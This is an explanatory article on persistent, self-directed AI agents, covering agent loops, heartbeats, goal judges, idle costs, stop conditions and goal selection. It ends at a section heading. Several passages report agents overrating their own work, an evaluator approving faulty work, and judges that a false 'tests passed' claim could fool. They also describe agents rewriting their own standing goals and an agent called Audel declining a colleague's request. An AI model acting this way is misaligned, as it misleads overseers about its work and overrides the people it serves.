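# AI agents that set their own goals and run indefinitely: how they are built, what goes wrong, and why organisations hesitate

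## What a self-directed, persistent agent is

An AI agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it act, such as by reading files, running commands or sending messages. Most agents work on a task that a person gave them and stop when they finish it. A self-directed, persistent agent may adopt, rank, drop or rewrite goals that nobody gave it, and its records and activity carry on from one stretch of work to the next with no planned end. Developers have tried to build such agents since the spring of 2023. By 2026 several companies were selling persistent agents. Self-direction is much rarer than persistence, and people often confuse the two.

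### From a model call to an agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text in an exchange known as a model call. Its context window is the maximum amount of text it can take into account in one call. Engineers measure this in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. The model keeps nothing when a call ends, so another program has to store anything a later call needs and send it again.

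That other program is the harness. *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a teaching page from a student security club at Florida Atlantic University, defines an agent as a model plus a harness. The harness writes the instructions that the model sees before any request, selects the files and past results that go into the context window, and supplies the tools. A tool is an action that the harness can perform for the model, such as reading a file or sending an email. The model only emits a request, such as "read the file at this path". The harness carries out the request, refuses it or holds it for a person's approval, and puts the result into the context window. If the harness has no tool for writing files, the model cannot write files, however capable it is.

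Repeating that exchange produces the basic agent loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* places "at the heart of every AI agent":

```
context = instructions + goal
repeat at most 50 times:
    reply = call_model(context)
    if reply requests a tool:
        result  = run_tool(reply)
        context = context + reply + result
    else:
        return reply to the user
```

Normally the loop ends when the model stops requesting tools and writes a closing message. In OpenAI's account of its coding agent Codex, control then returns to the user. The model may never write this message, so harnesses also cap the number of turns, the money spent or the time elapsed. FAU advises writing the cap before anything else.

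The context grows with every pass because each result stays in it, and the model processes all of it at every call. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 20,000 = 210,000 tokens over twenty steps, rather than 20,000. A long loop therefore gets expensive and eventually fills the context window. Harnesses deal with a full window by compaction, which replaces older text with a shorter summary and sometimes loses a detail that mattered.

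Nothing in the pseudocode fixes where the goal comes from, or what happens after the last line.

### How long it runs, and who decides what it works on

The word "autonomous" does not distinguish how long an agent runs from who decides what it works on. Familiar systems combine these two properties in different ways.

| System | How long it goes on | Who decides what it works on |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | One reply, then it waits | The user, message by message |
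| Coding agent with one task | Minutes or hours, until the task is done | The user; the agent picks the steps |
| Scheduled assistant | No planned end; it wakes at set times | The user, when writing the schedule |
| Agent pursuing a given goal overnight | Hours, until it meets the goal or a limit | The user; the agent picks the next subtask |
| Agent that picks its own projects | One session, or indefinitely | The agent |

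The overnight agent causes the most confusion because it looks independent. *Long-running Agents* (Osmani, 2026) describes a simple version that programmers call the Ralph loop. A script takes the next unfinished item from a task list, calls the agent on it, runs the tests, records the outcome in a progress file and starts again. The loop can run all night with nobody watching, but a person wrote the task list it works through.

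An agent can also choose its own work without running for long. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) gave agents no task and recorded what they did. In all six runs with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agents immediately set themselves projects, while in all three runs with Anthropic's Opus, they turned to philosophical inquiry. Nine runs is a small sample. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) nevertheless counts goal formulation among the weaknesses of current systems, which struggle to restructure their priorities or pursue objectives of their own. Both findings can be true, because inventing a project is easier than sticking with it or knowing when to drop it.

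Persistence also depends on more than how long an agent runs. *Agents in the Large* (Dou, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which calls a persistent agent "not simply a longer-running task agent", distinguishes a long-horizon task from a long-lived setting. The task may take days, but it has one objective and ends with it. The setting consists of a user's preferences, documents, past decisions and rules, and it outlasts every task done within it. Preparing one report is a task, while correcting a preference that should govern all future reports changes the setting, whether the user or the agent thought of the correction.

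A persistent agent does not have to compute all the time. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) classes a program that wakes once a day as always-on if its actions depend on records it kept from earlier days, but excludes one that runs every second and wipes its records between requests. By this definition, a chatbot with saved memories would count even if it acts only when someone opens it. For agents that work unattended, a stricter definition that requires continuing activity as well as lasting records is more useful.

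*Building always-on agents* (2026), from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the usual pattern. The agent spends most of its time asleep, using no tokens. When an event wakes it, it works through the ordinary agent loop, saves a record of what happened and goes back to sleep. Each stretch of work is called a run. The event that starts a run, whether a message, a timer or a signal from another program, is called a wake-up.

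### Five degrees of authority over goals

The answer to "who decides?" is seldom simply the person or simply the agent. Take an agent that looks after a software repository, the shared store of a program's code and its history. Its maintainer could give it any of five degrees of authority:

1. Carry out a task. The maintainer writes "fix the crash on the login page". The agent finds the fault, changes the code and stops.
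2. Split a task into subtasks. The maintainer asks for a move to a new database library. The agent lists the forty files that this affects, puts them in order and works through them.
3. Propose new goals. While fixing the login page, the agent notices that the tests take fifty minutes to run. It files a suggestion to shorten them and leaves the matter there until the maintainer agrees.
4. Adopt goals without asking. The agent notices the slow tests and spends the night speeding them up. The maintainer finds out in the morning.
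5. Rewrite standing goals. A standing goal stays in force across runs until someone, or the agent, changes it. Here it is "keep tests covering 90 per cent of the code". The agent concludes that the target breeds worthless tests and replaces it with "test everything that handles payments". Every later run starts from the new wording.

When an agent adopts a new goal instead of proposing it, the maintainer can't refuse it beforehand. Rewriting a standing goal is a bigger step, because it changes the standard by which the maintainer would judge all the agent's other work.

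Most published scales of autonomy don't measure whether an agent chooses its own goals. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer, who can only read the logs and press an emergency off switch. An agent that works through a person's task list overnight could reach the observer level without ever choosing a goal. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), written for supply chains, comes closer. Its levels rise from executing actions to forming tasks, decomposing goals and finally interpreting them, but the human owns the goal at every level, so the scale has no place for an agent that adopts its own goals.

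Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, argues that an agent's autonomy depends on whether somebody holds a mandate over it, rather than on where its goals came from. A mandate is a person's revocable authorisation for the agent to act on their behalf. Ferreira calls an agent with a mandate delegated and one without a mandate autonomous, even if a human wrote its goals. This is a good test of who is responsible for the agent's behaviour, but it does not tell the maintainer how much goal-setting the mandate should allow. Being able to revoke the mandate also helps little if the agent has already worked all night on the wrong task.

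An agent may also be able to do things it has no authority to do. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) illustrates this with emails, payments and databases. For example, being able to delete a database does not make deletion legitimate in pursuit of every goal. The paper also raises the questions of who may create or modify a goal, and whether a new observation may change the goal or only the agent's beliefs about how to reach it. Existing access controls attach permissions to a user's identity and check individual operations, so they cannot express a rule such as "you may edit this file, but not for that purpose".

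### From AutoGPT to the always-on products of 2026

The first wave came within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 30 March 2023 Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT, then spelled Auto-GPT. The project's description, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, said it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". At about the same time Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist in Seattle, noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, reports that Nakajima built a prototype, which a friend nicknamed BabyAGI, and then concluded that it worked better as a task agent than as an autonomous founder. The published version had 105 lines of working code.

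In both projects, the user supplied the goal and the software split it into subtasks, so neither was self-directed. Nakajima's original did not execute its responses, though other developers soon built versions that acted on the internet.

The models of the time could not handle even this modest degree of authority. TechTarget gives the example of an AutoGPT agent that, asked to research waterproof shoes, might end up studying only shoelaces. Agents also got caught in loops, which developers blamed on poor memory of what they had already tried. Every pass cost $0.03 per 1,000 tokens of GPT-4 input and $0.06 per 1,000 tokens of output. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist and the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental large bills were the most immediate risk. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one badly formatted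 action or failed tool call could also derail everything that followed.

The idea returned in November 2025, when the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger published the first version of a weekend project that became OpenClaw. The program runs continuously on the user's own computer and connects a language model to its files and commands. The user sends it messages from a phone through WhatsApp or Telegram. It took its present name at the end of January 2026 and, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026) in *ASTELD*, gathered 60,000 stars within four days on GitHub, where programmers share code. By 3 March it had more stars than any other software project there. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than use. Li and colleagues attribute its appeal to the fact that people could install it without knowing how to program.

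OpenClaw keeps its memory between sessions, and a timer wakes it every thirty minutes by default, according to *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026). *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) lists the text files that agents like OpenClaw load at the start of a session, including one for the agent's persona and one for its background tasks. Because the agent can edit these files with its ordinary tools, it can change what it works on, even if its operator (the person or organisation that set it up and is responsible for it) did not mean to allow that.

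Larger companies followed with hosted versions. Osmani describes Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, launched in April 2026, and a Google platform whose agents can run for days and keep a long-term memory of each user. These products increase how long an agent can run far more than they increase its control over its goals. Google's example is a week-long sales campaign. In September 2026, Ferreira observed that most agents still start work in response to something external, typically a request, a schedule or an event.

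Persistence worked in 2026 after failing in 2023 partly because the models had become more reliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimates how long a task a leading model can complete half the time. Osmani reports that this length has doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would have grown roughly fortyfold between AutoGPT's release and April 2026. A 50% success rate is still low for an agent that nobody is watching. Anthropic adds that recent models are better at interpreting what a user wants and checking in at the right time, which matters more for unattended work, but it provides no measurement of this.

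Costs also fell. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 5.5 cost 78% less per solved task than Opus 5 on one benchmark of long coding tasks, compared with 40% less on typical workloads. These figures come from the seller and cover only two successive models, so they don't measure the full fall since 2023. They do suggest that costs have fallen most for long tasks, the kind that left AutoGPT's users with large bills.

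The remaining change was in the harness. AutoGPT's successors keep their state outside the context window, in files or databases that survive a crash. Osmani explains that the Ralph loop stores the plan, progress notes and rules in separate files, which the model reads at the start of every call. The model still retains nothing between calls, but the files let it continue from earlier work.

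## How the loop keeps running

An agent with no planned end needs a harness that calls the model again after its closing message. Developers have found four ways to do this. The harness can wait for an event, check on a timer, keep going until a second model judges that the agent has met its goal, or keep asking the model for its next thought indefinitely. The trigger also largely determines what the next run is about. An incoming email gives the agent a subject, but an agent asked only for its next thought has to find its own.

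### Waiting for an event

In its November 2026 guide, Anthropic describes an agent that sleeps most of the time and relies on five components, which it calls primitives: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox. The inbox and timers wake the agent, memory carries information from one run to the next, permissions limit what the agent may do, and the outbox delivers its work to the user.

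The inbox deals with duplicate runs and lost events, which can occur when every source of events calls the agent directly. Suppose a customer's complaint arrives at nine o'clock, just as the daily timer starts the agent on unanswered mail. Two runs start and read the same records, but neither has any information about the other. The customer gets two replies, perhaps promising different refunds. If the program instead crashes as the email comes in, there is no record of the event and the customer gets no reply.

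An inbox stores incoming events so that their sources don't call the agent directly. A handler, usually a web address to which other programs send data, writes each event to a durable list, usually a database table. A separate worker reads the list and starts the agent's runs, so it can take events in turn. The list also keeps each event and its status after a crash. The inbox can discard duplicates, which matters because many services resend a notification if they get no acknowledgement.

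The inbox protects the event, but the work that follows needs its own protection. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents*, documentation from a company that hosts other people's programs, explains what happens when a machine restarts halfway through a run. Anything the agent saved to its database survives, including its schedule, but variables in memory, running timers and open network requests are lost. Cloudflare therefore has developers save checkpoints around expensive steps. In its example, the agent gathers material for a task, saves a checkpoint marked "prepared", hands the task to a helper agent and saves another marked "executed". If the crash comes after the second checkpoint, the agent only has to record the result. If it comes between the two, the agent repeats the task, which could mean sending a customer the same invoice twice. No general rule prevents this, and Cloudflare leaves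 developers to decide how the agent should recover in each kind of task.

Agents also need a way to resume after waiting for slow external work. An agent may start a twenty-minute software test, store the job's number and go to sleep. When the result wakes it, the new model call doesn't include the reason it started the test. The harness can replay the whole conversation, which is simple but makes the model reread everything. It can load a short note that the agent wrote before sleeping. Or it can load a plan with the current step marked, which Cloudflare considers the most robust choice for long-running agents.

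This bookkeeping keeps the cost of an idle agent close to zero. Cloudflare calculates that if 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at a time. Cloudflare sells this arrangement, but the arithmetic holds for any host that charges only for active time.

### Checking on a timer

An event can wake an agent only if somebody has connected its source. A heartbeat is a wake-up on a fixed timer that tells the agent to check whether anything needs doing, so it catches some of the events from sources nobody has connected. OpenClaw's heartbeat runs every half hour by default, but in July 2026 its documentation page, *Heartbeat*, gave a default of one hour for people who sign in through an Anthropic account.

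At each heartbeat, OpenClaw sends a standard message into the agent's main conversation, with instructions to read HEARTBEAT.md, a checklist in the agent's folder, follow it strictly, and not "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats". If nothing needs attention, the agent must reply HEARTBEAT_OK. The sample checklist has three lines: scan the inboxes for anything urgent, check in with the user during the day if nothing else is pending, and write down what is missing whenever a task is blocked.

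In simplified form, the procedure is:

```
every 30 minutes:
    if the time is outside the active hours:         skip
    if the main session or a scheduled job is busy:  try again later
    if HEARTBEAT.md exists but is empty:             skip
    if it lists timed tasks and none is due:         skip

    reply = run_agent_loop(history + heartbeat message + due tasks)

    if reply starts or ends with "HEARTBEAT_OK"
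       and the rest has at most 300 characters:
        discard reply
    else:
        send reply to the chosen chat, if there is one
    store the time at which each due task ran
```

Most of the skip conditions exist to avoid paying for unnecessary model calls. With timed tasks, for example, a user can ask for an inbox check every half-hour and a calendar check every two hours. OpenClaw compares the clock with the stored times and skips the call if neither check is due, so the model doesn't have to read its whole context just to work out whether two hours have passed.

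Some of these rules can surprise users. An empty checklist suppresses the run, but if the file is missing, the heartbeat goes ahead and the model decides what to do. Someone who deletes the checklist to stop the checks therefore gets the same number of runs with less guidance. Setting the interval to zero does stop them. The 300-character rule lets the agent add a few polite words to HEARTBEAT_OK without notifying anyone, but it also suppresses a short, urgent alert if the model includes the marker by mistake. By default, OpenClaw doesn't send heartbeat replies to any outside chat, although the run still happens, including any tool use. A user who wants to see the replies must first choose a destination.

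As long as a person writes the heartbeat's checklist, that person chooses the agent's goals. But OpenClaw suggests that users who want the checklist kept current add one sentence to the heartbeat message telling the agent to replace a stale checklist with a better one. The agent then writes the instructions it will follow half an hour later, in effect rewriting its own standing goals.

### Continuing until a judge agrees

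Unlike a heartbeat, which repeats the same prompt each time, a goal loop keeps the agent on one objective across many turns. A turn is one pass through the basic agent loop, up to the closing message. OpenAI added a `/goal` command to Codex on 30 April 2026. *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* (Willison, 2026) describes it as OpenAI's own version of the Ralph loop. Other developers copied the idea within months. The version in a harness called Hermes Agent shows the mechanism in detail.

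According to Nous Research's *Persistent Goals (/goal)*, the Hermes documentation, the user types `/goal` and an objective, such as fixing every failing test in a folder. The agent does one turn. Hermes then sends the goal and roughly the last four kilobytes of the agent's reply to a judge, which is a model call with instructions of its own. The judge returns a one-sentence reason and one of four verdicts:

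- "Done" ends the loop.
- "Blocked" pauses it, because the agent has explained that it cannot reach the goal or needs something from the user.
- "Continue" makes Hermes add a message telling the agent to carry on, which starts another turn.
- "Wait" leaves the agent alone while a slow process such as a software build runs, for up to 30 minutes if the judge is waiting for the process to exit.

Hermes pauses the goal after 20 continuation turns, whatever the judge has decided. The user can resume it, which resets the counter to zero, so the cap limits each stretch of work rather than the total. If a judge call fails or returns nonsense, Hermes treats the verdict as "continue" so that a network fault does not halt the work. If every judge call fails, the cap still pauses the loop after 20 turns.

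Unless the user picks another model, Hermes calls the same model that did the work to judge it. The judge reads the agent's description of the work and details of any background processes, but does not inspect the work itself. An agent that reports that its tests passed without having run them could well pass this check.

Nous Research offers two remedies. The user can write a completion contract, which names the end state, the evidence that would prove it, what must not change, which files are in scope and when to stop and ask. The judge then looks for the evidence named in the contract, such as the output of a test. A stricter option is a quality gate, a command that must succeed before Hermes asks the judge. If the command fails, the agent receives the error output and tries again, and after three retries the goal pauses. Passing a gate is much better evidence than the judge's verdict,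 but gates work only for goals that a command can test, which rules out goals such as correctly reporting the cause of a fault.

The coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI divide the roles of worker and judge differently. In Claude Code, a small, fast model checks the goal against the conversation so far, including any test results the agent has produced there. This evaluator can't run commands or open files, so the user has to set a goal that the agent's own output can demonstrate. Codex relies more on the worker's judgement. OpenAI's *Follow a goal* explains that Codex stops when it is confident that it has reached the stopping condition. According to Willison, a token budget can also end the loop.

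Claude Code has no default limit of 20 turns. A user who wants one writes "or stop after 20 turns" into the goal, and the evaluator applies it by reading the conversation. A counter in the harness is safer, because a model can miscount. Claude Code also has a check that Hermes' documentation does not describe. If the agent answers the evaluator for several turns without using a tool, Claude Code stops the loop and returns control to the user, because the two models are exchanging text without doing the work.

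### Asking for the next thought

All three designs leave the agent idle when it has nothing to do. *Headlong*, an open-source harness that the Laude Institute and MIT released in August 2026, keeps it thinking. The harness repeatedly prompts the model to choose its next thought based on its past ones. A thought can be a line of inner monologue or a script that the computer runs immediately.

Messages from people enter the same stream of thoughts as observations instead of starting a session, and the agent decides whether and when to answer. Laude's own agent, Audel, talks to a team over Slack and Telegram in this way. When one colleague asked it to pass on a message, Audel declined, then read the follow-up and chose not to answer.

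```
pause = 0
repeat forever:
    repeat:
        context = recent record + summaries of the older record
        reply   = call_model("choose the next thought", context)
        record  = record + reply
        if reply contains a script:
            record = record + run_script(reply)
    until reply contains no script, or a result is marked final

    wait until the pause ends or a message arrives
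    if a message arrived:
        record = record + message
        pause  = 0
    else:
        pause = next longer pause    # 5, 10, 20, 40 ... seconds, up to a cap
```

The outer loop has no exit. Each run schedules the next one, and the new wake-up goes into the record as another step. The record grows without limit, so Headlong keeps recent entries word for word and summarises older ones more and more briefly as they age.

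Mechanically, this is close to a heartbeat with a variable interval, since the agent computes nothing during the pause. The difference is in the prompt. OpenClaw prompts the model to check whether anything needs attention, to give a standard reply if nothing does, and to leave old tasks alone. Headlong has no such reply, so the model must produce a thought on every call. It sees its earlier thoughts as it does so, and the new thought becomes part of the input to the next call. A passing interest can thus grow into a project that nobody requested.

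Headlong has no closing condition, so it has to be stopped from outside the loop. The *Headlong* page on GitHub lists one command that pauses a single agent and another, described as a panic button, that stops every Headlong process on the machine. It also tells operators to use an access key with a spending cap, which may stop the agent if everyone forgets about it.

### What idle time costs

Laude puts the cost of keeping Audel thinking in the background at $1 to $2 an hour, using the models GLM or Grok. At that rate, running it nonstop for a year would cost $8,760 to $17,520.

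The agent slows down when nobody is talking to it. The pause between thoughts doubles from 5 seconds to 10, then 20, and so on up to a cap that the operator sets. With a cap of 320 seconds, and assuming the thoughts themselves take no time, the first six pauses last 5 + 10 + 20 + 40 + 80 + 160 = 315 seconds. The remaining 3,285 seconds of an hour have room for ten more pauses at the cap. The agent therefore has about 16 thoughts in a silent hour, compared with 720 if the pause stayed at 5 seconds.

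That 45-fold saving is an upper limit for these settings, because real thoughts take time. If each lasts 20 seconds, the agent has 15 thoughts in the hour with the growing pause and 144 with the fixed one, so the saving shrinks to about tenfold. Messages remove the pause, so an agent costs more to run in a busy team channel than in a quiet one.

A heartbeat on a 30-minute timer runs only 48 checks a day, but it can still be expensive because each check normally includes the whole conversation history. The technology site Notebookcheck reports that one OpenClaw user's agent sent 120,000 tokens to Anthropic's Opus model every half-hour to see whether it was time for a reminder, such as one to buy milk. Each check cost about $0.75 and in effect tested only whether it was daytime yet. Around 25 of them ran overnight, for a total of $18.75.

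OpenClaw can run each heartbeat in a fresh session with no history. The project estimates that this cuts a heartbeat from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. The table shows what these smaller heartbeats would cost at the price per token in the Notebookcheck case.

| What the agent does while idle | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Sleeps until an event arrives | No events | No tokens |
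| Heartbeat with a long history | 48 checks a day at $0.75 each | $13,140 |
| Heartbeat in a fresh session | 48 checks a day, 2,000 to 5,000 tokens each | $219 to $548 |
| Continuous thought in Headlong | $1 to $2 an hour | $8,760 to $17,520 |

An agent that checks a to-do list twice an hour can thus cost as much as one that runs continuously. The amount of text in each call and the price of the model matter as much as the number of calls. Running the heartbeat in a fresh session is cheaper, but the agent then can't see a promise it made in yesterday's chat, so the reminder about the milk survives only if it is in a file that the harness loads.

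All these figures are for agents that are waiting, and hard work costs more per hour. An engineer at Anthropic had a team of agents build a browser-based music-production program, which took about four hours and cost $124 in tokens, or about $31 an hour.

### Knowing when to stop

Anthropic's *Loop engineering* (2026), a guide from the Claude Code team, gives two stop conditions for scheduled work with nobody present. Each task ends when the agent reaches its goal, and the routine that keeps producing tasks runs until the user turns it off. A persistent agent likewise needs one rule for ending each run and another for ending the whole series.

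| What stops the loop | Example | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent judges that it has finished | Codex `/goal` | The agent overrates its work |
| Another model agrees | Claude Code `/goal` | The evaluator sees only the conversation |
| A command succeeds | Hermes quality gate | The command tests only part of the goal |
| A limit runs out | 20 turns in Hermes | It cuts off good work and bad work alike |
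| Activity dries up | Several turns without a tool in Claude Code | Useless activity still counts |
| A person intervenes | Headlong's stop command | Nobody may be watching |

Some earlier models had a marked tendency to stop too early. The Anthropic engineer found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up its work prematurely as its context window filled, a behaviour known as context anxiety. Compaction did not fix this, because the same conversation continued in shortened form. The engineer had to clear the window entirely and start a fresh agent with written handover notes. The behaviour had largely gone in the next model, Opus 4.5, so the engineer removed the resets. A harness can easily keep expensive workarounds for faults that newer models no longer have.

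Agents also overrate their own work. When asked to assess it, they praised it confidently even where a person could see that it was mediocre. The engineer gave the judging to a separate agent that opened the finished program and clicked through it as a user would. At first this agent was too lenient as well. It found real faults, then reasoned that they were minor and approved the work. The engineer had to read its logs and rewrite its instructions several times to make it strict, but this was still easier than making the builder critical of its own work.

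The engineer compared the two set-ups on a program for making simple video games. The single agent's program looked right, but the game characters did not respond to the controls. A team of a planner, a builder and an evaluator produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. This comparison doesn't isolate the evaluator's effect, because the planner had also expanded a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features. The music program gives clearer evidence of that effect, because the evaluator reported that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. A judge that read only the builder's closing message would almost certainly have missed this fault.

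A strict evaluator brings the opposite risk, that the agent keeps polishing for too long. In the engineer's website design work, a builder and an evaluator went through 5 to 15 rounds per site. Scores generally rose and then levelled off, while the designs became more complicated. The engineer regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A loop that always delivers its latest version will sometimes deliver a worse one, so the harness should at least keep the earlier versions and their scores.

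Stopping as soon as the scores level off may also be a mistake. For an imaginary Dutch art museum, the ninth round had produced a polished but predictable page. In the tenth, the builder threw it away and made a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The engineer had not seen a leap like this come from just one attempt. But this is one case, and it doesn't show how a harness could predict whether a tenth round will be worth running.

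### When the harness gets in the way

Faults in the harness can also break a loop or keep it going for no reason. OpenClaw warns that if a user assigns heartbeats to a small, cheap model to save money, that model may remain in place for the next ordinary turn, where the conversation is too long for its context window. Claude Code had a problem that could keep a loop going needlessly. If background work holds up a goal for 30 minutes, the harness can start a turn on its own to ask the agent to look into it. Anthropic set no limit on these check-ins when it introduced them for idle sessions. A later version allows three before the user has to return.

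Laude reports a more basic failure in Headlong, where Audel accidentally stopped its own service three times and nothing restarted it. A loop that schedules its own next wake-up cannot do so once it has stopped, so a separate program or a person has to restart it. Laude then added a guard that blocks any attempt by Audel to stop its own service.

The most instructive failure came from a safety feature that worked as designed. Headlong lets an agent start copies of itself to work on parts of a problem and merge their results into its own record. It also had a watchdog that killed any command that produced no output for 30 seconds, to stop programs that had hung. But a copy also produces no output while it waits for a model to respond. On its first night Audel designed several experiments with copies, and the watchdog killed most of them. Audel struggled with the problem for about 40 minutes,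 then largely stopped delegating. It merged results from copies an average of 32 times a day in its first two days and once a day over the next twelve.

Laude attributes the fall to the watchdog. Some decline was likely anyway, because the first two days were a burst of experiments, but the failed commands and the 40-minute struggle make Laude's explanation convincing. An agent that forgot everything between tasks would have tried delegating again the next morning. Audel kept a record of its failures, and so kept avoiding delegation, a habit it had formed in response to a fault in the harness. Laude has since reworked the watchdog but still has to persuade Audel to try delegating again.

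## How an agent chooses goals when nobody gives it one

The harness calls the model even when the inbox is empty and the checklist is complete. If the agent is allowed to adopt its own goals, the model then has to come up with one, usually in a sentence or two that no program checks. Those sentences cover several steps, and the agent can fail at any of them.

### The steps from an observation to a goal

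1. Gather observations and memories. The harness loads recent events, file listings and saved notes into the context window. If a half-finished project appears in none of them, the model will not think of resuming it.
2. Generate candidates. The model writes down things it could do next.
3. Rank them. The model compares the candidates by value, cost and chance of success. It may use numbers, but a phrase such as "the most useful thing now would be" often has to do.
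4. Adopt one. The agent begins to act on its choice.
5. Record it. The agent writes the goal to a file, ideally with the reason for it, the evidence that would show it is done and a condition for giving up. Without this record, the next run starts again from the first step.
6. Close it. A later run reads the record and marks the goal as finished, suspends it while something else takes priority, or drops it.

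The harness can do some of this work. OpenLife, a system built on top of OpenClaw (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, *OpenLife*, 2026), has a separate background process that lists what the agent could do now, given its memory and what it perceives. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an agent that starts an unattended session once its user has been away for 30 minutes. The agent picks its own tasks, but only from routines for inspection and self-improvement that its developers built in, and a policy rules out payments, publishing and destructive changes.

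Suppose the agent that looks after a software repository has three possible goals on a night when its maintainer has left it nothing to do: shorten the fifty-minute test run, rewrite an installation guide that confuses new users, or move the program to a new database library. To rank them, it multiplies each goal's chance of success by the hours of the maintainer's time that success would save over a year. It then subtracts the hours the maintainer will spend reviewing the work, whether or not it succeeds.

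| Candidate | Value | Cost | Chance of success | Score | Score if the chance is 5 points lower | Score if it is 5 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the tests | 100 | 20 | 60% | 40 | 35 | 45 |
| Rewrite the guide | 50 | 8 | 90% | 37 | 34.5 | 39.5 |
| Change the database library | 300 | 90 | 40% | 30 | 15 | 45 |

The agent chooses to shorten the tests. If it had put their chance of success at 55% instead of 60%, the guide would have scored higher, by 37 to 35. If it had kept the tests at 60% but put the database at 45%, the database would have scored higher, by 45 to 40. Nobody can estimate the odds of a database migration to within five percentage points, least of all a language model with no record of its earlier attempts. These errors affect ambitious goals most, since each percentage point changes the database's score by three hours and the guide's by only half an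 hour.

The value column is a bigger problem than the odds because it depends on what someone thinks is worth having. An agent that valued new knowledge over the maintainer's time might choose the database precisely because it will probably go wrong.

### Older ways of choosing

Researchers worked on these steps long before language models. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists belief-desire-intention agents as one of three historic types of AI agent. Such an agent's beliefs are what it takes to be true, and its desires are what it would like to bring about. Desires may conflict, but intentions, which are the desires the agent has committed to, should not. The idea goes back to the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued in the 1980s that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to paint the kitchen on Saturday stops weighing other plans for that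 day, which saves thought and lets other people rely on the plan.

In the 1990s Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff turned this into a program loop. On each pass, the agent generates options from new events, deliberates, adds the chosen options to its intentions, acts, and then drops any intention it has achieved or can no longer achieve. They also distinguished three levels of commitment. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is impossible. An open-minded agent also gives up when the result is no longer one of its goals.

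Belief-desire-intention programs mostly drew on goals and plans that a programmer wrote in advance. Goal reasoning is meant to handle events that the programmer did not foresee. Researchers at the US Naval Research Laboratory tried out one version, goal-driven autonomy, in a naval simulation around 2010. In this version, the agent predicts the results of its plan and watches for a mismatch. When it finds one, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides whether the new goal should displace the current one. An agent escorting a convoy might find a ship damaged with no enemy in sight, infer that there is a submarine, and set out to find it, although it was ordered only to escort the convoy.

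Autotelic agents, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", set themselves goals in order to learn, without needing a surprise to prompt them. Many choose by learning progress, the recent change in their success rate at each goal. Suppose that over its last hundred attempts a robot arm's success rate has risen from 10% to 40% at stacking blocks, but stayed at 98% at pushing them and at zero at juggling them. The arm practises stacking, because that is the only task it is getting better at. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is this machine playing?* that an engineered signal such as learning progress or novelty still defines what counts as development for these agents.

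Voyager, a 2023 agent that played the video game Minecraft, used GPT-4 to choose its goals in natural language. GPT-4 proposed each task based on what the agent was carrying, what was nearby and which tasks it had completed or failed. The developers called this an automatic curriculum. Voyager saved working programs as skills to reuse, so it gained abilities without any change to the model. Its overall direction still came from the prompt, which specified varied discoveries.

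### An agent that may replace the user's task

Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, gave similar freedom to an agent working in an ordinary folder of files. They used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and added a goal-setting step to the basic agent loop. The harness first shows the model the user's request, if there is one. The model may modify or replace that request, and must propose a task if there is none. It writes the task between two markers so that the harness can extract it. The agent works on the task in the usual loop, then stores a summary in a file that it can read in later runs. The system prompt tells the agent to be curious, explore its folder and write down its progress.

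The agent reliably followed long, detailed instructions, even when they involved several files. When asked to find the program that modelled an agent and say what its user would ask next, it opened the right file, saw that the queries were stored in a list, and returned the query after the one it was answering. It was also very good at solving the tasks it set itself.

The agent was much worse at choosing its own tasks. Left alone over several runs, it built a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a prime-number checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which such exercises are common, and add that the model has probably never been trained to generate tasks. The agent explored its folder only if the prompt encouraged it to, and then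 often got stuck rereading the same files.

Much of the repetition came from the recording step. Sometimes the agent did not record that it had completed a task, or recorded the result without the task, so it proposed the same task in the next run. Telling it to store the task, the action and the outcome together produced the most varied goals. User feedback worked for only one run because the agent did not save it.

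The agent also gave up too early on vague requests, and it could answer questions about "the agent" in the code but not the same questions about itself. These are qualitative observations of one small model, and larger models have since become much better at following vague requests. The gaps in the agent's records have more to do with the harness than with the model's size, so a better model would not automatically close them.

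Changkun, a software blogger, ran a more elaborate system for a week, in which one agent set goals, a second carried them out, a third tested the results and a fourth documented them. The agents kept working, but they moved from building substantial features to renaming variables and handling conditions that would never arise. One possible reason, based on the scoring rule, is that tiny changes take almost no effort and nearly always succeed, so an agent will favour them unless it must choose goals of substantial value.

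### Eighteen runs without a task

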